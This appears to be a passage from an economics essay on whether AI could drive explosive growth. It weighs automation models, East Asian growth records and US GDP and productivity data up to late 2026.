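In the fast simulation, the March version has growth of 4.2% at the start, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The newer figures are 4.7%, 7.3% and 13.0%, which presumably makes income infinite sooner. By 2050 income is 23.5 times its old trend. Jones and Tonetti emphasise how slow this explosion is, given that every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers do. But the 13% growth in 2040 in their extreme case is in the middle of the range that Amodei, the head of an AI company, gave for the effect of AI.

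The fast simulation starts with US income per person growing at 4.7%, but actual income has not been growing that fast. Its dates make more sense as years after machines begin to improve at the simulated rate, if they ever do.

### Might the human tasks run out sooner?

In the slow simulation, automation speeds up only gradually from its historical pace. At a constant 1.7% a year, the share of tasks done by people would halve every 41 years and would not fall from 19% to 1% until nearly 2200. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that this pace is out of date, because AI systems now learn skills that carry over from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the change. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping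 a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any such task that growth requires, and expects growth to reach 30% or more by 2040.

For the human share to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, machines would have to take over tasks about 25 times as fast as they have since 1950. The blogger's main evidence is METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which cover work on computers. Extending that trend to physical work is the weakest step, since Moravec's paradox predicts that machines will struggle with physical work. The reply is clearly right, though, that the elasticity determines how much slow human tasks hold back growth only while some tasks still need people. Once machines can do every task, the remaining weak links are things like energy supply.

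Coey raises a different problem with the model. Each new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed proportion, whereas real inventors would concentrate on whatever was holding the economy back, because that would be most profitable. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows through investment in AI. This changes the model less than it seems to, since capital can already replace workers completely at any task it can do. The model lacks a single technology that becomes able to do many tasks at once. Coey concedes that listing such changes is far easier than building them into a working model.

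Substitution may also be easier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model with an elasticity of about 0.6 across tasks. In that model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires AI to automate 50 to 70% of them. According to the ceiling formula, making work worth 30% of the economy free raises output by 73% at that elasticity, enough for three years of growth at 20%. For growth to stay that high, AI must keep taking over more tasks.

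Latham-Proença's growth calculator, which also assumes easier substitution, gives growth of 7.7% a year if machines do half of human tasks and 12.1% if they do three quarters. If labour earns two thirds of income, those tasks are worth a third and a half of the economy respectively. With an elasticity of 0.5 and 2% growth from other sources, the one-off gains from automating them would sustain either growth rate for only about seven and a half years. The calculator's results might therefore match those with an elasticity of 0.5 for most of a decade and then diverge.

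An example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows that the elasticity of substitution between types of work can matter more than the number of tasks left to people. Cognitive and physical work each have an exponent of one half in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the elasticity between them is one. The example assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and that computing power grows by 22% a year. Machines then take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. In the 80 years between, people do all the physical work and earn half of all income, yet Bara's formula implies that output grows by about 10% a year. If the elasticity were 0.5, free cognitive work would only double output once. The 92-year wait results from the assumed growth in computing power, which has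 recently been growing about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, machines would take over physical work after 19 years if computing were all that robots lacked.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe how automation could spread by itself. AI systems need data about a task to do it well, and machines generate such data as they work, which makes them better at those tasks and similar ones. If every task is connected to every other through a chain of similar ones, machines eventually do almost everything, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Once output also pays for more machines, growth becomes explosive in finite time, even if extra data brings steeply diminishing returns.

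Weak links can help in this model. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the economy has to keep producing plenty of the tasks that machines do badly, and this generates the data that machines lack.

The last tasks are still slow to automate. Farboodi and colleagues show that, leaving out the growth of capital, the share of work done by people follows a power law in time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. A well-connected core of industries may also automate quickly while data barely reach the rest of the economy. The paper supports the claim that automation can reinforce itself, but it gives no dates and so does not show that the process would finish by 2040.

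### What double-digit growth would need

Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, but they consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet money that growth will stay below 15%. They list five assumptions that they say must all hold for growth to reach double digits. These assumptions are not independent, because AI that can run a laboratory can probably run a warehouse too. The chance that all five hold is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities, which would be only 17% if each were 70% likely.

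Forecasts of very fast growth assume rapid automation throughout the economy, but earlier technologies spread slowly. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882 but electricity overtook steam in US industry only in 1920. Electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence agency DARPA held its race for them in 2005. The best counterargument is that AI could spread faster because it reaches offices through computers that people already own and can help to install itself. This applies to software but not to robots, which must be built in factories that mostly do not exist yet.

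Fast growth also requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines make. Moll and Imas doubt that they will, partly because some messy jobs resist automation and some physical inputs are scarce, and partly because of relational goods, which people value because another person provides them. These probably include live music, sport and care. Real GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending, so a shift towards such goods can slow growth sharply. Suppose the output of automated goods grows 30% a year and everything else grows 2%. The economy grows by 21.6% if automated goods take 70% of spending, but by 7.6% if they take 20%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two groups, the share of automated goods would fall from 70% to 20% in about nine years.

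The best reply is that investment could keep growth high for a long time even if consumers spent most of their money on each other's work, though the new machines would eventually have to produce something people want. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, more than half of output goes into new machines, and buyers don't pay extra for machines built by people.

The list also requires that someone buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. If automation cuts wages, workers buy less, and firms have little reason to build factories. But everything the economy sells is income to somebody, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes. Jones points out that a world transformed by AI would have an enormous amount of income to redistribute. Governments might be slow to redistribute it, and demand could be weak for a few years, but this seems more likely to delay very fast growth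 than to prevent it.

Moll and Imas also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since breaking one link can disable the whole chain. Someone could, for example, use AI that writes superhuman software to attack the financial system. But a single attack that destroyed 5% of a year's output would set back an economy growing at 10% by only about half a year. Attacks would keep growth in single digits only if they came repeatedly or frightened companies and governments into using AI much less.

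The last assumption is that AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively. Weak links apply here too, because computers can invert matrices very quickly but, as Jones says, people still decide which matrix to invert. The estimates in the last section don't settle whether technology will improve this fast. The assumption is also stronger than necessary. Korinek and Suh's automated economy grows at 18% a year because its machines multiply, and at an elasticity of 0.5, machines that took over 90% of work within ten years would produce growth of 26% a year even if research didn't speed up. Research matters mainly because nobody yet sells a robot that can do most physical jobs at a price employers would pay.

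## Countries that have grown at seven per cent or more

The only very fast growth we can study so far happened in economies where people did most of the work. In 2008 the Commission on Growth and Development, a panel of policymakers and economists chaired by Michael Spence, listed 13 economies whose real GDP had grown by 7% or more a year for at least 25 years since 1950. They were Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. An economy that grows 7% a year for 25 years ends up 5.4 times as large. The 7% refers to total output, not output per person.

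Most of the 13 had slowed well before the Commission wrote. Brazil's output per person grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years, according to *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014). India and Vietnam were the strongest candidates to join the list. By 2010, output per person had grown by 5.5% a year for 21 years in Vietnam and by 6.3% a year for eight years in India. Population growth brought total growth in both countries to around 7% a year or more.

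### China and South Korea

China's output per person grew by 7.6% a year from 1977 to 1991 and by 8.6% from 1991 to 2010. It rose more than thirteenfold over those 33 years, or nearly four doublings. Total output grew faster. In *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, Werker (2012) searched World Bank data from 1960 to 2010 for periods of at least eight years in which a country's real GDP growth averaged 10% or more a year. China's period ran from 1977 to 2010. An economy growing by 10% a year for 33 years would reach 23 times its starting size.

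South Korea's output per person grew by 6.3% a year from 1962 to 1982 and 8.4% a year from 1982 to 1991, which made it seven times as large in 29 years. Sarel (1995), in *Growth in East Asia*, calculated that the average Korean in 1990 was at least 638% richer than their parents had been in 1960, compared with 72% for the average person outside Asia.

Both countries then slowed. South Korea's growth per person fell to 4.4% after 1991, which lengthened the doubling time from under nine years to sixteen. China's official figures show total growth of about 6% a year from 2013 to 2023 and 5% in 2024, half the rate of the years before 2010. The table gives Pritchett and Summers' rates for these two countries and five others.

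| Economy | Years | Yearly growth per person | Doublings | Yearly growth per person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–1970 | 9.0% | 1.4 | 3.4% |
| China | 1977–2010 | 8.2% | 3.8 | data end in 2010 |
| Singapore | 1968–1980 | 7.9% | 1.3 | 4.2% |
| South Korea | 1962–1991 | 6.9% | 2.8 | 4.4% |
| Taiwan | 1962–1994 | 6.8% | 3.0 | 3.5% |
| Ireland | 1987–2002 | 6.4% | 1.3 | 0.4% |
| Brazil | 1967–1980 | 5.2% | 1.0 | 0.0% |

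### Where the growth came from

Growth accounting is the usual way to divide a country's growth among its causes. Economists multiply the growth of capital by capital's share of income, do the same for labour, and subtract both from the growth of output. The remainder is growth in TFP. Alwyn Young, then an economist at MIT, did this for four East Asian economies in a 1995 article. Felipe and McCombie (2023), in *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth*, reprint the results, which leave out farming in South Korea and Taiwan:

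| Economy | Output growth | From capital | From labour | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1966–1990 | 10.3% | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan, 1966–1990 | 9.4% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Singapore, 1966–1990 | 8.7% | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Hong Kong, 1966–1991 | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Total factor productivity was the smallest source of growth in every economy except Hong Kong, and in Singapore it contributed almost nothing. Most of the growth came from a rapid increase in machines, buildings and workers.

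The working-paper version of *The Tyranny of Numbers* (Young, 1994) shows where the extra capital and labour came from. Investment in South Korea rose from about 5% of GDP in the early 1950s to nearly 40% in 1991. In Singapore it rose from 11% in 1960 to 47% in 1984, not far below the 56% in Korinek and Suh's automated economy. In Solow's model a higher investment rate raises growth only temporarily, but South Korea's rate kept rising for four decades, so each new boost came before the last had faded. The country's capital outside farming grew by 13.7% a year between 1966 and 1990, much faster than output, and by the end each unit of output used more than twice as much capital as at the start.

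The share of Singapore's population with a job also rose, from 27% in 1966 to 51% in 1990, partly because families had fewer children and more women took paid work. This contributed 2.6 percentage points of the 6.6% yearly growth in output per person. Another rise in the same proportion would require 96% of the population, including children, to work.

Workers also became better educated, and many moved from farms to factories, where each worker produced more. In 1966 about a quarter of South Korean workers had attended secondary school, and by 1990 three quarters had. Young estimates that schooling added about 1% a year to the growth of labour input in each of the four economies. South Korea's manufacturing workforce grew by 6.3% a year, while its total workforce grew by 2.8%. Excluding farming lowers the measured growth of output per worker by 0.7 percentage points a year in South Korea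 and 0.6 in Taiwan, and by as much as 2.2 in Taiwan during the 1970s.

Young calls these gains "one-shot increases", or level effects. A farm worker, for example, can move to a factory only once. If all these gains had stopped and TFP had kept growing at 1.7% a year, South Korea's output per worker would have grown by about 2.5% a year, using Solow's multiplier of 1.5. That is close to the 2% trend in the United States.

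By Young's estimates, TFP in the four economies grew no faster than in many other countries, and more slowly than in Japan, where it grew by 4.1% a year from 1952 to 1973. Fast TFP growth would be expected, because companies in all four economies bought foreign machines and copied foreign methods. Part of the explanation may be that much of the technology was built into the machines, and growth accounting credits that to capital.

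### The dispute over productivity

Paul Krugman brought Young's findings to a wide audience in 1994. He argued that East Asia, like the Soviet Union in the 1950s and 1960s, had grown through "perspiration" rather than "inspiration", and that diminishing returns would end its growth as they had ended the Soviet Union's. All four economies slowed, as he predicted, but Singapore's output per person still grew by 4.2% a year over the 30 years to 2010, twice the rate at the frontier.

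The measurements were also disputed, above all for Singapore. Young's figures imply that the return on capital there fell from 37% in the mid-1960s to 13% in the mid-1980s. *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (Hsieh, 2002) found that market returns had stayed roughly constant, and concluded that the national accounts overstated investment. Hsieh therefore estimated TFP from wages and returns to capital. If companies can pay workers more without paying the owners of capital less, they must be producing more from the same labour and capital. For Singapore, this method gave annual TFP growth more than two percentage points higher than Young's, and for Taiwan one point higher. The two methods agreed for South Korea and Hong Kong.

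Young replied that Hsieh had left out changes in the tax code and made errors in his calculations, and that after correction both methods gave very low TFP growth for Singapore. Hsieh disagreed.

*Growth Accounting with Misallocation* (Fernald and Neiman, 2010) offers the best explanation of the gap. Singapore's government gave favoured companies cheap capital and tax breaks, and some companies earned monopoly profits. Young's method counts those profits as part of the return on capital. If they shrank relative to the capital stock, the measured return fell even though the market cost of capital did not. On their estimates, technology in Singapore got slightly worse over the period, much as Young had found. The favoured sector's output grew by nearly 10% a year for two decades while its technology declined, despite large amounts of foreign investment.

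Another dispute is over the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. If it is below one, capital's share of income should fall when machines multiply much faster than workers, but in East Asia that share stayed roughly constant. Richard Nelson and Howard Pack argued in 1999 that new labour-saving methods had kept it from falling. If that is right, growth accounting gives capital's growth too much weight and credits capital with some of technology's contribution. Felipe and McCombie corrected for this over a 30-year period. With an elasticity of 0.6, yearly TFP growth rises from 1.8% to 2.6% in South Korea and from 0.1% to 1.0% in Singapore. With an elasticity of 0.2, it rises to 3.6% and 2.6%. The same correction also raises TFP growth in rich countries, so it does not make East Asia look more exceptional.

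Even a correct division of growth among its sources would not show how much each one caused. Better methods make factories profitable, so without those methods people would have built fewer factories. Felipe and McCombie argue that a single production function can describe a whole economy only under conditions that real economies never meet. If they are right, Young's results are meaningless, and so are the forecasts of 18% growth from full automation, which depend on the same kind of function.

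This dispute matters for the argument about AI, which relies on machines multiplying rather than on better methods. On Young's estimates and on Fernald and Neiman's, Singapore grew at more than 8% a year for over two decades with little or no help from better technology. On Hsieh's, better technology accounted for a good part of the growth. South Korea is a less disputed example. Accumulation accounts for more than 8 of the 10.3 percentage points of its growth on both Young's and Hsieh's figures, though not after a correction for a low elasticity.

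### How long fast growth lasts

Pritchett and Summers identified 28 periods in which a country's output per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median period lasted nine years, only one year more than the shortest their method could detect. Of the 21 periods that had ended by 2010, 19 ended with slower growth. The other two, South Korea's in 1982 and China's in 1991, ended with even faster growth. Median growth afterwards was 2.1% a year, close to the world average.

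Unusually fast growth tends to be followed by more ordinary growth, because part of what made it fast was temporary. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A country whose growth is five percentage points above average in one decade is likely to be only one or two points above average in the next. Growth in the 1990s explained less than 6% of the differences between countries' growth in the 2000s. Pritchett and Summers infer that lasting features of a country, such as its geography or culture, cannot explain most of its growth, because its growth rate does not persist as those features do.

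They used the pattern to forecast China's growth per person from 2013 to 2023. Extending the previous decade's rate gave 9.7% a year, while their regression gave 5.0%. China's official figures imply about 5.5% after allowing for population growth, so the regression was far closer.

Approaching the technological frontier explains less of the slowdowns in fast-growing countries than one might expect, even though it leaves a country fewer methods to copy. In Pritchett and Summers' data, a country with China's income in 2011 and average growth had a 4.5% likelihood of a marked slowdown, while one with the same income and China's growth had a 14.4% likelihood. Raising the country's income to $20,000 per person, nearly three times China's level, added only about one percentage point to either figure. Many countries stopped growing fast while still far from the frontier. Brazil did in 1980, and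 after Jordan's boom ended in 1982, its output per person shrank by more than 4% a year.

Fast growth may be somewhat less fragile than the record suggests. The seven periods still under way in 2010 are counted only up to that year, which lowers the median length. Pritchett and Summers also find that booms persist more than slumps. Even so, only China, Taiwan and South Korea kept growth per person above 6% for more than 20 years.

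### Oil, recoveries and accounting

Werker found 33 periods in 50 years when a country's total output grew by at least 10% a year, and 148 when it grew by between 6% and 7%. South Korea is not among the 33 because its whole economy, including farming, grew by about 8.5% a year. Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong each had one period of 10% growth or more, early in their development. Only China grew that fast throughout its development.

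Natural resources drove or supported growth in 17 of the cases. GDP includes the value of oil pumped within a country's borders, so a new oil field raises it as soon as pumping starts. Suppose an economy produces 100 and a new field adds 40 a year. If production builds up over four years, growth from oil alone is 8.8% a year. It then drops to zero, even though the field is still producing. Equatorial Guinea met Werker's standard from 1989 to 2010 in this way. Guyana, which began pumping oil at the end of 2019, is the latest example, and its real GDP is now several times what it was then. Growth like this is weak evidence of how fast people can build an economy, because the oil was already there and foreign companies brought the equipment to extract it.

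In nine cases growth was partly recovery from conflict, as in Rwanda, Bosnia and Liberia. Rebuilding is faster than building from scratch because workers, skills and plans often survive, as do many roads and buildings. Growth measured from the bottom of a slump can therefore be misleading. After the Great Leap Forward, a disastrous campaign of forced industrialisation, China's output in 1962 was only 64% of its 1959 level. By 1966 it had grown by 77%, or about 15% a year, but growth over the seven years from 1959 was only 1.8% a year. Many economies had a milder slump and recovery during the pandemic, shrinking in 2020 and growing unusually fast in 2021 as shops and factories reopened.

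Ireland's GDP rose by 26% in 2015, on the first official estimate, mostly because a few multinational companies had moved intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries. The earnings from those assets then counted as Irish output, although the people and factories in Ireland were producing little more than before. The boom of 1987 to 2002, by contrast, raised output per person for 15 years. An AI company could cause a jump like the one in 2015 by moving ownership of its models to a small country, so it makes sense to look at several years of growth and more than one country before concluding that AI has sped up growth.

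Werker also found that the 33 double-digit cases had weaker legal rights and higher business start-up costs than the others. They earned an average of 24% of GDP from natural resources, against 7.5% in the slower group. Good institutions were therefore not necessary for a burst of 10% growth, since oil or recovery could produce one without them. Lasting growth seems to have needed more than that. Werker notes that the countries that carried out serious reforms went on to have more varied economies and stronger political development.

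### Faster growth than any on record

South Korea's capital outside farming grew about 27-fold in 24 years, doubling about every five years. This is good evidence that a country can build factories, roads and power stations that fast for decades, and that its institutions can cope with the upheaval. An automated economy growing at 14% a year would need its capital to grow at about the same pace, and one growing at 30% would need its capital to double about twice as fast.

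South Korea could also buy machines that foreign companies had already designed and sell to customers in richer countries, help that a frontier economy would lack. The world as a whole has nobody else to trade with, and Davidson's threshold for explosive growth applies to the whole world. Even very fast growth in large countries raises world growth only moderately. Pritchett and Summers calculated that if China and India had kept up their growth rates of 2000 to 2010 and everyone else had grown at 2%, the world economy would have grown by 3.5% a year from 2013 to 2023.

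Growth at the technological frontier is so steady that someone who knew Denmark's income in 1910, and its growth of 1.9% a year around that time, could have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1%. Forecasters who expect AI to bring growth of 10% or more to the United States therefore have no historical precedent, whereas those who expected 10% from China in 1990 had Japan as a precedent.

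The historical record is a poor measure of how unlikely 30% growth is, because every economy in it depended on human workers. Pritchett and Summers put the average growth of output per person at 2% a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of two percentage points. By that measure, growth of 30% would be 14 standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible under a bell-shaped distribution. But the supply of workers limited how fast these economies could grow. In South Korea, perhaps the best case for fast growth through accumulation, labour input outside farming grew by 6.4% a year, counting longer schooling and the move from farms. With total factor productivity growth of 1.7%, Solow's model gives steady growth of about 9%, and rising investment explains the rest of the 10.3% growth. The model therefore predicts that economies limited by the supply of workers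 will top out near 10%, as they have. People who expect explosive growth and people who doubt it can both accept that prediction, so the absence of faster cases favours neither side.

The East Asian economies are still the closest example of what happens when labour becomes less scarce. For a generation, labour in their factories and offices grew two or three times as fast as the population, and economic growth rose with it. The supply of extra labour shrank as fewer people were left on the farms and schooling levelled off. AI systems and robots would not run out in the same way, but nobody has yet seen an economy in which they do the work that former farm workers did.

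## Whether AI has raised measured growth so far

AI systems have done some paid work since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and companies have spent heavily on the data centres that run them. US output statistics are one of the first places to look for signs that this has pushed growth well above its old rate, because most of the leading AI companies are American. Those statistics show the economy growing at a fairly ordinary rate, with one very strong recent quarter.

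### US and world growth up to late 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that compiles GDP, reports each quarter's growth as an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if it kept up that pace for a year. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose 1.1% from the previous quarter, or 4.3% at an annual rate. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) links this growth to consumer spending and to spending on AI data centres and software.

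BEA first estimates a quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it several times as better data arrive. The first estimates below come from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page of past releases. The last column gives the figures as of early December 2026.

| Quarter | First estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
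| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Average | 2.1% | 2.3% |

The average revision was 0.8 percentage points, nearly the difference between 2% and 3% growth. Part of the weakness at the end of 2025 came from a federal government shutdown, when output in Washington fell at a rate of 8.3%. Growth averaged about 2.2% over the four quarters of 2025, if BEA's spring figure of 4.4% for the third quarter still stands. At 2.3% a year, the US economy doubles in about 30 years. It has grown by about 3% a year since the Second World War, but for much of that time its workforce grew faster than it does now. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports a running estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

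Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of AI's effect because it removes the effect of a growing workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), productivity in US business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the whole year it grew 2.4%, while hours worked rose only 0.2%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of 2007 to 2019 and close to the 2.2% average since 1947. It is slower than the 2.8% a year that the economist Chad Syverson estimated for 1995 to 2004, when companies were installing computers and connecting them to the internet.

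Manufacturing has done much worse, with output per hour growing 0.3% a year since 2019 and falling slightly over the past year. The argument for very fast growth depends on factories making robots and chips ever more cheaply, and US factories as a whole show no sign of that yet.

The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The Iran war has raised oil prices by about 41%, and the IMF thinks the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage. It expects the US economy to grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. At 3.1% a year, the world economy would double in just under 23 years.

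### What the data-centre boom adds

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building data centres adds to spending, whether or not anyone later uses them well, and people who use AI may produce more per hour. The first effect is much easier to estimate.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the US spends about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres and the equipment inside them. Some of this would have happened anyway, but the part above the 2015 to 2022 trend reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on foreign equipment doesn't add to GDP, which counts only what a country produces. When a US company buys $100 of servers made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, and GDP subtracts imports, so the total doesn't change. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes abroad, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP spent on US production.

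The AI boom also affects GDP indirectly. Construction workers spend their wages, which adds to demand, but the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) responds to higher demand with higher interest rates, which discourage house building. Furman estimated these effects with the model that the Fed's staff use for forecasting. They seem nearly to cancel out, since the model also gives a rise in GDP of about 0.3%. The stock market boom adds about as much again, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. With this effect included, the gain in GDP is 0.6%. The AI boom began in mid-2024, so it has added a little over a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth.

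Data-centre spending raises the level of GDP but does not permanently raise its growth rate. In Furman's simulation, if data-centre spending settles at 1.6% of GDP, the spending alone raises GDP by about 0.45% at the end of 2028 and adds nothing to growth after that. If the spending stopped and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

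The estimate comes from one model, as Furman acknowledges. The import share is an assumption, and trade data suggest it could be higher, which would make the effect smaller. But even a far larger boom would add little to GDP directly. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that investment will average 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than Americans spent on canals, railways or electrification. If a quarter of that went to American goods and labour, the direct addition would be about 0.9% of GDP.

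World GDP has no imports to subtract, so the servers count towards it wherever they are made. The IMF forecasts that South Korea, which makes many of the memory chips, will grow 3.3% in 2026 (summarised by Hou, 2026, in the Chinese newspaper Yicai). The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so extra spending of 1.3% of US GDP is about a third of 1% of world GDP. The net addition to world output is smaller, because some of the workers and factories involved would otherwise have made something else.

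### Whether using AI has raised productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, made the best-known case that AI has already raised measured growth. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he compared output with hours worked. In February 2026 the government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025, while output seemed to be growing at 3.7% in the last quarter. More output from fewer workers than previously estimated means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

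He also explained why the gain had taken so long, using what he and two colleagues call the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a new technology first spends time retraining staff and reorganising work. Statisticians count those hours as an input but don't count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity is too low. Later the know-how raises output, and measured productivity is too high. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, uses the same curve to describe AI. The idea is plausible, but it can explain both weak and strong productivity, so the recent figures are a weak test of it.

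Part of Brynjolfsson's evidence soon weakened. Five days after Ma's article, BEA's first estimate of growth in the last quarter of 2025 was 1.4%, not 3.7%, and the estimate is now 0.2%. Productivity grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to official figures from March reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. He was right about hours, since BLS that month lowered its estimates of hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and raised its productivity estimates to match. The newest data also support his argument, since productivity has now grown by 2.4% over a year in which hours hardly rose.

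The data don't show growth taking off in 2025, since productivity had already risen 2.7% in 2024, according to Marketplace (2025), before later upward revisions. A Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far, and that the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. It adds that most US firms use AI little or not at all. Furman thinks a small gain is starting to appear, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

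Studies of companies have found similar results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but a gain of about 30% in two specific uses. These findings are compatible, because a 30% gain in work that makes up 3% of the economy raises output by less than 1%. The effect is smaller still if, as in software, much of the extra output is held up at the next stage. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives, who reported positive effects and expected larger ones. Measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived.

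The official accounts cannot isolate AI directly because they have no line for it. Two BEA economists, Highfill and Samuels (2026), tried to estimate its effect from industry data in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Their baseline model suggests that AI raises productivity and reduces the use of other inputs, but their overall results are mixed.

In the third quarter of 2026 workers received 52.7% of business output as pay, the lowest share since the BLS series began in 1947. Models in which machines take over workers' tasks predict that this share will fall. But the measured share had been falling for about two decades before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the main reason for the decline.

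### How many years of data would settle it

Growth varies so much from year to year that a modest change in its trend takes a long time to detect. Since 1950, yearly growth in US GDP has had a standard deviation of about two percentage points, mostly because of recessions. Averaging over *n* years shrinks this noise by a factor of √*n*. Suppose growth shifts upwards by *d* points and economists want a four in five chance of detecting it, using the usual test that mistakes chance for a real change one time in twenty. The number of years they need is

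*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the test, and 0.84, which comes from the four in five chance. The table applies the formula to a country whose trend was 2%, with *s* at its post-war value and at 1.5, roughly its value in calmer decades.

| New trend | Years needed, *s* = 2 | Years needed, *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31 | 18 |
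| 4% | 8 | 4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 2 |
| 10% | under 1 | under 1 |

Telling a 3% trend from a 2% trend therefore takes about 20 to 30 years of data. Economists who accepted a 50% chance of missing the change would still need 15 years at the higher value of *s*. These figures are optimistic, because they assume that economists know the old trend exactly and that each year's growth is independent of the last.

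By the same formula, it would have taken about ten years to confirm the surge of 1995 to 2005, which was ending by then. The evidence for a surge today is weaker still. Since 2019 productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster than from 2007 to 2019. With yearly variation of 1.5 points, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two such periods, in either direction, about one time in four.

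The statistics can't yet confirm or rule out that AI has added half a percentage point a year to growth. They do show that growth has not reached 10% a year. Growth that fast would be obvious within about a year, though economists might argue for longer about how much of it was recovery from a slump.

### What GDP would miss

If AI output grew very fast, GDP might not record all of it, because GDP mostly counts things that people sell. A household that pays an accountant $500 to prepare its tax return adds $500 to GDP. If a free chatbot prepares the return next year and the household saves the $500, GDP falls by $500 even though the household is better off. Cooking, cleaning and caring for children at home are outside GDP, so a robot that took over the housework would add only what its owner paid for it. Earlier technologies have produced similar gains. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom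 is doing for Americans*, cites studies that find large benefits to households from online shopping and fast internet access.

Improvements in quality are a second difficulty. Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month and becomes twice as useful. Real output doubles if statisticians decide that the price of a given amount of help has halved, but doesn't change if they record the same price. They have to make a judgement like this for every product that improves. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment in that quarter, mainly because BEA had new data on software prices. The same GDP revision then raised the BLS estimate of productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9%. So part of that quarter's productivity growth, the highest in six years, depends on how much statisticians think software prices rose. Carollo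 and colleagues note that software has become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. If so, statisticians understate real output if they treat the whole increase as inflation.

Falling prices can shrink a good's share of spending, and with it the good's weight in GDP growth. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, computers' share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If the volume of computing had grown 30% a year throughout, it would have added 1.3 percentage points to annual GDP growth at the start of that period but only 0.9 at the end.

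The share could have fallen much further. Suppose the price of computing fell by 20% a year relative to other things, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The share would have halved about every six years and reached a third of 1% after 23 years. Instead it stayed near 3%, presumably because people kept finding new uses for computers. AI may be the largest such use yet, and if companies give it more tasks, its share of spending could rise even as its price falls.

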